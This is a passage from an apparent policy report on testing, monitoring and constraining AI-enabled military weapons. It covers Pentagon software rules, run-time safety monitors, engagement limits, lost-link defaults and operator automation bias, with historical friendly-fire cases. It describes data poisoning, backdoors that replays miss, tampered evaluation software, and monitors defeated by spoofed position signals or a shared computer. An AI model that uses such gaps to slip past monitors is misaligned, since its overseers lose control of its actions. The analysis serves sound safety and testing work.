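Those rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), instruction 8430.01, which took effect on 8 September 2026. It covers nearly all Pentagon software except what is still in research or prototyping. Everything that runs on Pentagon networks must come with machine-readable evidence of its components, how developers built it and how secure it is. The build process must generate a history of the software's origin and a cryptographic chain of custody.

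Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, and the developers remain accountable for the result. The rule matters for test evidence because a few lines of code that crop the camera's picture differently would change every image the gun's model receives, without changing its weights.

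In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, an official at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren says that teams reject about 70% of this code before production. That suggests real scrutiny, but the figure doesn't measure how many faults get through in the other 30%.

Nobody can tell what a model does by reading its billion weights, the way a reviewer can read code. For AI-enabled capabilities, the instruction requires teams to verify performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them in operation. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". As worded, that covers the AI tools that help programmers, but not necessarily the data used to train the gun's own model. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* describes a draft of the instruction with an "AI Bill of Materials" that included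 training data. Investigators would need a record like that to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

### What Congress has required

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. A report to Congress on current practice was due by 31 August. The policy must address tampering, model theft, malicious prompts, supply-chain attacks and model files that run an attacker's program when loaded. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline.

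*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) is mainly about contractors. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and theft, and then make contractors follow it. The framework protects weights, training data and the software that evaluates a model's trustworthiness. Including evaluation software is sensible, since an attacker who controls the scoring can make a bad model pass. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the two sections could help against insiders and outsiders who poison training data. But section 1513 sets no date for finishing the framework, and it requires the Pentagon to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development.

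Another provision requires a team from across the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing the models themselves, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group ARI, identifies this provision as section 1533. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, gives the deadline as June 2027, so programmes that field models before then may have to rely on their own criteria.

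### Which updates need new tests

Updates are a security measure, because an unpatched flaw lets intruders in and a model that stays the same for a year gives the enemy a year to find its weak points. In a 2025 report, the National Academies call for defence programmes to build a testable version of the entire software system, ideally every day. A computer can replay recordings overnight, but the gun's field trials take five months. If a new model arrives every month and each change voids all the trials, the gun will never have valid field evidence.

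A more workable rule is that a change voids the evidence that depended on whatever changed:

| Change | What still holds | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the operating system | Nearly everything, if the model gives the same answers at the same speed | Replays of recordings, and timing tests |
| New confidence threshold | Trials in which testers logged the model's confidence, once they recalculate the results | Trials with crews, who will see more or fewer alarms |
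| Retrained model | Tests of the motors, the radio link and the stop command | Accuracy tests, red-team attacks and some field trials |
| New camera | The same mechanical and radio tests | Everything that depends on the pictures |
| New location or enemy tactics | Evidence that the files are unchanged | Tests in the new conditions |

The first row has official support, since the Tailoring Guide requires engineers to retest a model after fixing serious flaws in the software around it. The last row is easy to overlook because the system changes without anyone issuing an update, as when an agent's memory grows.

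For a retrained model, testers can rescue some of the old evidence. The new model's failures are either cases that the old one also got wrong or new mistakes, so:

p_new ≤ p_old + r

Here p_new and p_old are the two models' failure rates, and r is the rate of new mistakes, meaning cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose 2,995 trials without a failure have shown that p_old is at most 1 in 1,000. At 200 friendly aircraft a day, the base collects about 30,000 recordings in five months. If engineers replay them all through both models and find no new mistakes, r is at most 1 in 10,000, so the new model's failure rate is at most 1.1 in 1,000. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, but the combined limit has only 90%, because either one could be wrong.

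This works only if the engineers did not use the recordings for retraining, and if the recordings are as independent and realistic as proper trials. The recordings can't expose a backdoor unless they happen to contain its trigger. If engineers compare each update only with the one before, small changes add up, and ten updates like this one raise the limit to 2 in 1,000, twice the original. Engineers should compare each update with the last version that went through full trials.

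The present rules divide among several people the judgement of whether a changed system needs new tests or review. The authorising official looks for a change in cybersecurity risk. The programme manager sets the triggers for new operational tests, and the senior reviewers of autonomous weapons see a modified weapon only if it "substantially" differs from the one they approved. A retrained model could fall short of all these thresholds and still behave differently. If everyone agreed on a single list of triggers before fielding, such a change would be less likely to be missed. The list would also be harder to relax when commanders want an update quickly.

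A crew will sometimes be right to want an update before its field trials are finished. If the enemy finds the gun's blind path, the crew can't wait five months for a repair. They could install a new model that has passed the replays and approve each shot themselves until the trials are done. Manual 5000.101 also requires testers to support ways of going back to an earlier version if problems appear. Going back restores the tested version, but it also restores the flaw the update was meant to fix.

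A fielded system cannot be kept the same as the tested one if the supplier can change or withdraw the model on its own. In their 2026 contract dispute, Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses of its model, and the Pentagon wanted no limits on lawful uses. Whichever side prevails, the test results will reliably apply to the fielded system only if the contract fixes the model version and requires notice before any change.

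## Limits enforced while the system operates

Even if a contract prevents changes to the model version, the model can still encounter fog, vehicles or tricks that nobody tested it against. Engineers can reduce the damage with run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a set limit.

### Monitor, switch and backup

Take a drone that an AI model steers and that must stay above 100 m. Many times a second, the drone's computers go through the same steps:

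1. The model proposes an action, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor works out where that action would put the drone, and whether a simple backup manoeuvre could still keep it above 100 m from there. The backup here is to level the wings and pull up.
3. If the backup would still work, the switch passes the model's command to the controls. If not, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to act well above the limit, because a diving drone loses height before it levels out:

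switching height = limit + height lost in the pull-up + height lost to delay + measurement error

Suppose the drone dives at 100 m/s at an angle of 30°. It loses 33 m of height while pulling up along a curve with a radius of 250 m. Half a second of delay adds another 25 m, and the height reading may be wrong by 20 m. The backup must therefore take over at about 180 m.

The safety proof is short. The drone starts in a position from which the backup would work, and the switch accepts a command only if the backup would still work afterwards. The drone therefore stays above 100 m whatever the model proposes. For this to hold, engineers have to prove something about each part:

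- The monitor catches every command that would put the backup out of reach, even when its measurements are as wrong as they are allowed to be.
- The switch hands over control within half a second, and no fault in the model can block it.
- The backup works from every position in which the monitor might call on it, including with a full load and in strong wind.

The main advantage of a monitor is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the model. The monitor uses only height, speed and dive angle, and engineers know the physics that connects them, so they can check it over its whole range. They can't check the model this way because no equation defines which million-pixel pictures show a truck. But the proof about the monitor doesn't hold if its assumptions are wrong, for example if a damaged wing halves the strength of the pull-up. It also covers only the stated limit, so a drone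 that never drops below 100 m can still attack the wrong truck.

### The F-16 and the X-62A

The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground collision avoidance system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the complex controller is a human pilot. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of the dive that followed.

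The designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to pull up, because pulling up during ordinary low flying would disrupt missions and pilots would switch it off. The same problem arises with monitors on weapons, since a crew under attack will look for a way around a monitor that blocks good shots.

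The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified for experiments. In 2023, machine-learning software flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit, ready to take over, and the aircraft could also return control to them when it reached a programmed limit. These protections did not depend on the learned software, so engineers could change that software between flights without redoing the safety case. A small attack drone has no pilot aboard as a backup. The dogfights also involved no real missile launches, so they provide evidence about flying close to another aircraft but little evidence about choosing targets.

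### Why a target is harder than a height

An altimeter measures height with a known margin of error, but no sensor measures whether a target is lawful. A truck that carried ammunition in the morning may carry wounded soldiers in the afternoon, with the same shape and heat. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago is protected from attack once he surrenders. The law also requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

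Engineers could use a second image model to check the first, but the second would also be a learned system that nobody can verify, and the two will tend to make the same mistakes if they learned from similar pictures.

A simple monitor can still enforce crude conditions. The anti-drone gun's monitor could block any shot at an object more than 3 m long. If the monitor measured length correctly, this would protect airliners and helicopters even if the model went badly wrong, but it would not protect a television crew's small drone.

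The gun also has no safe backup action. An aircraft about to hit the ground is nearly always better off climbing, but if the gun holds fire, an attacking drone may get through. In this respect, run-time assurance is better suited to a drone that hunts for targets far from base, because the drone can usually abandon an attack without endangering anyone on its own side.

### Six limits on a weapon

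The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires weapons to stay within a time frame, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match the commander's intentions. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the directive's 2012 edition, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon could search a whole province for a month and still comply if the commander intended it.

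**Area.** A monitor can compare the drone's position with a boundary on a map, but it needs a margin too. A drone flying at 40 m/s straight towards the boundary might need 400 m to turn. A one-second delay adds 40 m and position error adds 50 m, so the drone must start turning 490 m before the boundary. In a box 2 km wide, that leaves a strip about 1 km wide in which the model can steer freely.

A **time limit** relies on a clock, which is easy to check and, if it is inside the weapon, hard for an opponent to alter. Choosing how long the limit should be is harder. Suppose a commander knows that there are no civilian vehicles within 5 km of the search area. A car travelling at 60 km/h could get there in five minutes, so after that the commander's information is out of date.

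**Target class.** A limit on what a system may attack is most dependable when a crude measurement can enforce it. A gun meant for missiles could be set not to fire at anything slower than 500 km/h, which would spare cars and people on foot. A rule to fire only at missile launchers is less dependable because it relies on the same target recognition whose errors the limit is supposed to guard against.

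**Number of engagements.** If snow makes a model mistake ambulances for launchers, a drone limited to two strikes will stop after hitting two ambulances. A hundred drones with the same model and limit could hit two hundred, unless they also have a combined limit, which requires them to communicate. An opponent can send cheap drones to use up a defensive gun's limit.

**Abort.** The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Ending an engagement requires a working link, an operator who notices the error, and enough time. If a munition is six seconds from impact, and the operator takes four seconds to react and the link adds a one-second delay, the abort order arrives one second before impact. The weapon must also authenticate the order, or an opponent could send a fake one.

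**Self-deactivation.** A weapon can deactivate itself after a set time without a communications link. The mechanism can fail and leave a live weapon on the ground, and even when it works, the opponent may recover the electronics intact. A gun that defends a base and deactivates at a fixed hour also leaves the base open to anyone who has worked out the schedule.

### When the link is lost

The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 explicitly limited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

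The 2023 edition does not repeat this rule, which was plain enough for engineers to turn into a test. Even so, the practical effect is probably small, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and so needs the senior reviews unless it is exempt. Officials could also have approved such a weapon through those reviews under the old edition.

A change to the exemption for supervised defensive weapons may matter more. As Scharre points out, the old exemption applied only where people were stationed with the weapon and could shut it down by hand. The 2023 edition also exempts weapons that operators supervise over a network. Jamming could cut off the operators, and the directive has no specific rule on whether the weapon must then stop firing.

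Suppose an operator sends an armed drone against a tank column on the north road, and jamming cuts the link ten minutes later. The drone then has 40 minutes of fuel left and is 20 minutes from home. With a five-minute reserve, it can wait 15 minutes before it has to turn back.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle and wait | The jamming is likely to be brief | The drone is an easy target, and a false position signal could draw it across a border |
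| Return | The drone can navigate without satellite signals | A cheap jammer defeats the mission, and the drone's own side may shoot it down if jamming blocks its identification signal |
| Land | The ground below is empty and in friendly hands | The drone hits somebody, or the opponent captures it and studies the model |
| Continue | The munition is seconds from the chosen target | The target has changed, and an order to call off the attack cannot arrive |

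Continuing is risky even though the operator has selected the column. At 30 km/h, the tanks could have travelled 5 km in those ten minutes. The drone would have to find them again, and its model might select a different column, or buses following the tanks. The old rule would have allowed an attack only on the original column, but the drone's software would still have had to identify that column.

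A sensible default is to lock the weapon, hold for up to 15 minutes and then return. An exception for the last few seconds of an attack is defensible, because a munition that breaks off that late may come down somewhere more dangerous. However, an opponent who learns of the default can end any mission with 15 minutes of jamming. Armies that face heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to let drones continue and also choose targets.

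### Monitoring after fielding

A run-time monitor acts within a second, but other problems build up over weeks, as when the season changes or opponents adopt a new kind of drone. The 2023 directive makes the service that owns a weapon responsible for noticing changes that require new tests, and the Pentagon's operational test office sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Scharre notes that these duties are new and links them to the brittleness of AI. Even so, three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey, which covered weapons and other tools, did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects.

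One job is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A recogniser that knows only tanks, trucks and buses must pick one of them when it sees a tractor, and it may report high confidence in the answer. Engineers can instead measure how far a picture is from the training pictures:

d = √( Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Here zᵢ is the value of one feature of the new picture, such as its brightness, and μᵢ (mu) and σᵢ (sigma) are the average and usual spread of that feature in the training pictures. Suppose engineers use two features, and 99% of the training pictures have a distance d below 3. If a new picture is 3 spreads from the average on one feature and 4 on the other, its distance is 5, so the monitor flags it.

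The same threshold flags 1% of ordinary pictures, or 100 false warnings a day from a camera that takes 10,000 pictures a day. It also misses good decoys, such as an inflatable launcher, because they look like the real object and so their distance is small.

A drift alarm monitors many results together for changes. Suppose the gun's model normally labels 2% of objects as hostile, or about 20 in every 1,000. If the objects are independent, chance alone will rarely push that number above 33, so engineers could set the alarm to go off at 34. A failing model could trigger it, but so could a real increase in attacks, and somebody has to check the recordings to find out which. The alarm may also miss a failure in which the model labels ten birds as hostile and misses ten drones, because the total stays the same.

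Logs make that investigation possible. For each shot, the gun should record the picture, the model version, the label, the monitor's decision and any order from the crew. A munition destroys its own log when it explodes, so it has to transmit the important parts beforehand, which jamming may prevent.

Agentic systems need more checks during operation because some evidence about them exists only once people use them. Richard and colleagues propose monitoring agents' behaviour for shifts in their goals, periodically remeasuring their normal performance, and fielding them in stages. The decision to field then becomes "a continuing act" instead of a single approval. They also warn that when agents delegate tasks to one another, failures more quickly affect the picture commanders see. A weekly check would be too slow to catch an error that reaches a target list in seconds.

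### When the monitor is deceived too

A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the model can fail at the same moment. Suppose an opponent's fake satellite signal shifts the drone's apparent position by 2 km. The model steers towards the wrong valley, and the area monitor allows every turn because the false position is inside the boundary. The monitor fails even though its code has no fault and the proof is correct, because the proof applies only when the reported position is within 50 m of the true one.

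Inertial navigation can limit the deception because it estimates position from the drone's own accelerations and turns, which an opponent cannot spoof by radio. However, its errors grow with time. Suppose it is accurate to 150 m after 15 minutes, and the monitor rejects any satellite position more than 150 m from the inertial one. The opponent can then mislead the drone by at most 300 m. If engineers allow for 300 m of position error instead of 50 m, the drone has to start turning 740 m before the boundary. The strip where it can fly freely in the 2 km box shrinks from about 1 km to 520 m.

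If the limits a monitor enforces are stored on the computer that runs the model, a hacker who gains access to one can probably change the other. Using separate computers adds weight and draws more power, and a small drone has little capacity for either.

### Who can withdraw a system

One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". For a single gun, the crew's stop command can meet this requirement. But a fault in the model affects every gun that uses it, so somebody needs the authority to suspend all of them.

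The directive does not clearly name that person. Senior commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, which gives them grounds to stop when conditions change. The owning service has to identify and address changes that require new tests, but the directive does not state whether troops may keep using the weapon in the meantime.

The supplier cannot fill this gap, because the June presidential memo bars companies from disabling deployed models, as Constantin reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026). A company that discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the Pentagon, so the warning has to reach an official who can act on it quickly.

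Trump's order to update the directive could lead to a version that settles who that official is, or to one that weakens the monitoring duties. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the risks that a rapid update could pose to US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also objected to the "compressed" timetable.

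Suspending every gun after one wrong shot would expose every base at once. A service could instead decide in advance that after two unexplained shots at friendly aircraft within a week, at any base, all the guns would switch to a mode in which the crew approves each shot.

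## When operators catch machine errors, and when they do not

Making the crew approve each shot protects friendly aircraft only if the crew rejects the gun's mistakes. Testers can measure how often it does so, just as they measure the range of the camera:

wrong shots per friendly aircraft = e × (1 − c)

Here e is the share of friendly aircraft that the gun's model labels hostile, and c is the crew's catch rate, the share of those mistakes that the crew rejects. If e is 1 in 1,000 and c is 80%, the gun fires at 1 friendly aircraft in 5,000. At the base with 200 friendly aircraft a day, it fires at one about every 25 days.

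The catch rate can fall when the machine improves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Suppose better training data cut the model's error rate, e, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Suppose also that the crew, now rarely seeing a mistake, gets used to approving, and its catch rate drops from 80% to 20%. Wrong shots then fall only from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 aircraft, although the model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

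To stop an error, a person needs four things:

- **Time** to notice the error and act before the weapon hits.
- **Independent information**, such as a radio call to the pilot or a picture from another sensor, that does not repeat the machine's mistake.
- **Understanding of the system**, including which mode it is in and where it tends to fail.
- **Authority to refuse**, without expecting punishment if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

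The accidents of 1988 and 2003 and the false alarm of 1983 all involved older automation without machine learning, but the operators still had to decide whether to believe what their consoles showed.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its computer classifies objects by flight path and other features, using rules that engineers wrote. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

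On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

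The British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) request, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

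The crew therefore had almost no independent information. They also understood the system's weaknesses poorly, because their training had taught them to react quickly and trust it, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. They had little time, but waiting would probably have helped, since the board thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew had authority to hold fire, because the rules allowed the shot in self-defence but, as the board describes them, did not require it.

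US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are more useful for preventing another accident, because a crew can follow every procedure and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the procedures are bad.

Commanders then tried to add a human check before firing by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare for a shot, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor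 found no missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The missing condition here was understanding, since the officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot about it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist, thinks the board judged in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He has some stake in the argument, since he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software.

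The Army had evidence of the problem before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying aircraft, but the results never reached crew training, so they could not help operators recognise the fault. Patriot officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

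Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. US batteries carried out 11 engagements, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the rate per flight was about 1 in 20,000. Testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a wrong shot to show beforehand, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 20,000. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, so switching off the automation could also have led to deaths.

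After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This made friendly aircraft safer. No more missiles came, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before engaging a ballistic missile.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas in Iran, and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter, but the recordings showed a climbing aircraft that transmitted a civilian code.

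Fogarty's team thought the F-14 identification might have come from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had left his identification equipment set to the airport's position after the airliner moved away, so he could have received a reply from an aircraft still there. The team also thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort what they read.

The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had full authority to refuse, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The information that could have saved the aircraft was on the ship's consoles, but the large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to compare successive readings on a small display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

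The crew misunderstood data that were largely right. This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because they believed one another's reports over the machine's measurements. A display that made the climb obvious might have helped, but training crews to be more suspicious of computers would not have.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses the case to illustrate the risks of computerised warning, while noting that it did not involve machine learning.

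Much of the public detail comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later, which makes it weaker evidence than an inquiry held at the time. By his account, the system showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike, and ground radars did not confirm them. He also knew that the system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He could not launch or cancel a nuclear attack, but he had several minutes to decide what to report.

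All four conditions therefore held, but only barely. One success is not enough to estimate how often operators catch such errors. Nobody knows how many other officers would have reported an attack in Petrov's place, and he later admitted he had not been certain. Horowitz worries that a future officer with too much confidence in an AI warning system would be less likely to question it.

### The Gettysburg and the strikes of 2026

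On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18F returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. Yemen's Houthi forces really had attacked the carrier's group. A US official told The War Zone that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

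The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, Janes reported. Investigators found that the commanding officer's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). That information was poor because Link 16, the network that connects ships and jets, regularly went down and the group had left repeated faults in the identification system essentially unaddressed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and its operators did not know about the identification fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

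The commanding officer had the authority to hold fire, but independent information was unreliable and the new shift did not understand the state of its equipment. As with Patriot, the operators at the consoles were unaware of a fault that others in the organisation knew about. The reported causes concern people, training and equipment, and do not establish that AI played any role.

The same standard should apply to strikes in 2026 that press reports attribute to AI-assisted targeting. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) reports that US forces have used decision-support software in operations, most recently in Iran, and that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. The use of such software in a campaign does not show that it caused a particular mistake. An investigator would need to recover the software's recommendation and the data behind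 it, and find out what the officers saw. The investigator would also need to ask whether the officers would have chosen the same target without the software, since an out-of-date address could lead to the same strike if they were working from a paper list.

### An experiment in nine countries

Accident inquiries cannot show how often people follow bad advice from machines, because few people investigate the errors that somebody catches. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

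Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft. After most answers, a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was human or AI, whether it was well trained or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

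Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Half of the advice was wrong, so it should have contradicted the participant's first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements. Describing the AI as extensively tested and trained raised the switching rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder images raised it by 3.5 points.

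Switching rose and then fell as people's background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience, increased. In the researchers' statistical model, participants with the least background switched 20% of the time when the adviser was an AI, compared with a peak of 25% among those with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them better at judging it.

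The main measure does not fully support that interpretation, because it counts every switch, whether the participant corrected an error on good advice or abandoned a correct answer. A further analysis partly addresses this problem. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of these switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

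The experiment also did not assign people different amounts of AI education, so some other trait of those with more background could explain the curve. The curve's upper end is uncertain too, because only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. The participants were members of the public who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. A trained crew might resist bad advice more often, or less often if it has been trained to trust the system. The percentages should not be used in a safety calculation for a weapon, but the results are reason enough for an army to test whether a short AI course improves its operators' judgement or only their confidence.

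Research on people supervising vehicles and other machines offers some guidance on when operators catch errors. Richard and colleagues reviewed this research and found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. The time available is one of the best predictors of whether someone can take over, and often matters more than experience. Explanations from the machine do not always help, because they can make a recommendation seem more plausible and so increase over-reliance.

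### Safeguard or formality

Hawley's experience with Patriot made him doubt assurances, like the Pentagon's, that a human is always in the loop. He writes that developers and users thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls satisfied the requirement for human control. If the crew lacks adequate training, he argues, the weapon is in practice fully automated.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a similar argument about decision-support software, which narrows the choices before a person sees them. Suppose the software combines an intercepted call, a satellite image and several social-media posts into one ranked target. An officer who reads only the summary has no independent information to check it against, however long she studies it. She needs access to the original sources, and preferably a colleague who has assessed them without seeing the software's ranking.

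Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is how people use and over-rely on machines, rather than autonomy itself. This is persuasive about Patriot but incomplete, because the Tornado's transponder fault and Patriot's broad classification rules were technical problems that better operators would not have fixed.

People sometimes overrule the machine, so human review is not always a formality. Petrov rejected a warning when the stakes were enormous, and even untrained participants in the nine-country experiment seem to have kept their own answer in about half of disagreements. People can be a real safeguard when they have hours to examine a target and can consult other sources. When they have one minute, a silent identification system and training that rewards quick firing, their review is usually a formality.

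Operators who would otherwise catch a machine's errors can miss them when the workload is too heavy. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, one officer can examine 24 targets in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes 240, checking them all would take ten officers, and an officer working alone would have to approve most of them almost unread. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. That would work only if commanders limited the number of targets to what their staff could check, which would mean giving up some of the speed they bought the software for.

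### Testing the operator and machine together

A high approval rate is hard to interpret because, as Richard and colleagues point out, the rate rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They advise measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why. Testers still need to know which recommendations were wrong to tell whether operators are catching errors.

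Testers can measure how often crews catch errors by planting some. The anti-drone gun makes about one mistake every five days, so crews would see only about 12 in a 60-day trial, which is too few. Testers could hide 40 false "hostile" labels among thousands of normal passes, with the gun unable to fire. If crews rejected 30 of them, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%, assuming the results were independent. Planting more errors per shift would be quicker, but crews would soon expect them and pay more attention than they would on a quiet night at the base.

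The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. A crew may easily reject a passenger jet labelled as a drone but accept a bird with the same label, so a test that uses convenient examples could badly overstate the share of real errors the crew would catch.

Testers must also count the correct recommendations that the crew rejects. A crew that rejects half of all recommendations at random will catch half of the errors, but it will also let through half of the attacking drones. A useful crew rejects a much larger share of wrong recommendations than of right ones. Comparing the crew and gun together with the gun alone, and with the crew working without the model's labels, would show whether each is helping the other.

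The same trials can test the four conditions separately:

| Condition | What testers change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Crews get 60, 20 or 5 seconds | How quickly the catch rate falls |
| Independent information | The data link or identification system fails | Whether crews notice, and whether they hold fire |
| Understanding | The gun changes mode shortly before a new shift arrives | Whether the new crew can state what will make it fire |
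| Authority | A senior officer urges the crew to shoot at a planted friendly aircraft | How often the crew still refuses |

These tests should use ordinary crews, including some who are tired and near the end of a shift. The manufacturer's engineers would probably do better, but they will not operate the gun in combat. Crews also need repeat tests after fielding, because months of correct labels may lower their catch rate even if the software stays the same. Planting false targets while the gun is defending a base would be reckless, so the repeat tests should use recorded attacks on a console not connected to the weapon.

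## What can happen when an opponent's AI is interfered with

In a war, an army will jam, deceive and hack the equipment that enemy crews rely on. It can test how its own crews cope with false targets by planting them on a disconnected console, but it can't run that test on the enemy's crews. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim, CSET, 2023) describes how AI failures could lead to accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation. The examples below are invented and involve two neighbouring countries, A and B, in a crisis in which both expect fighting.

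### Three routes to escalation

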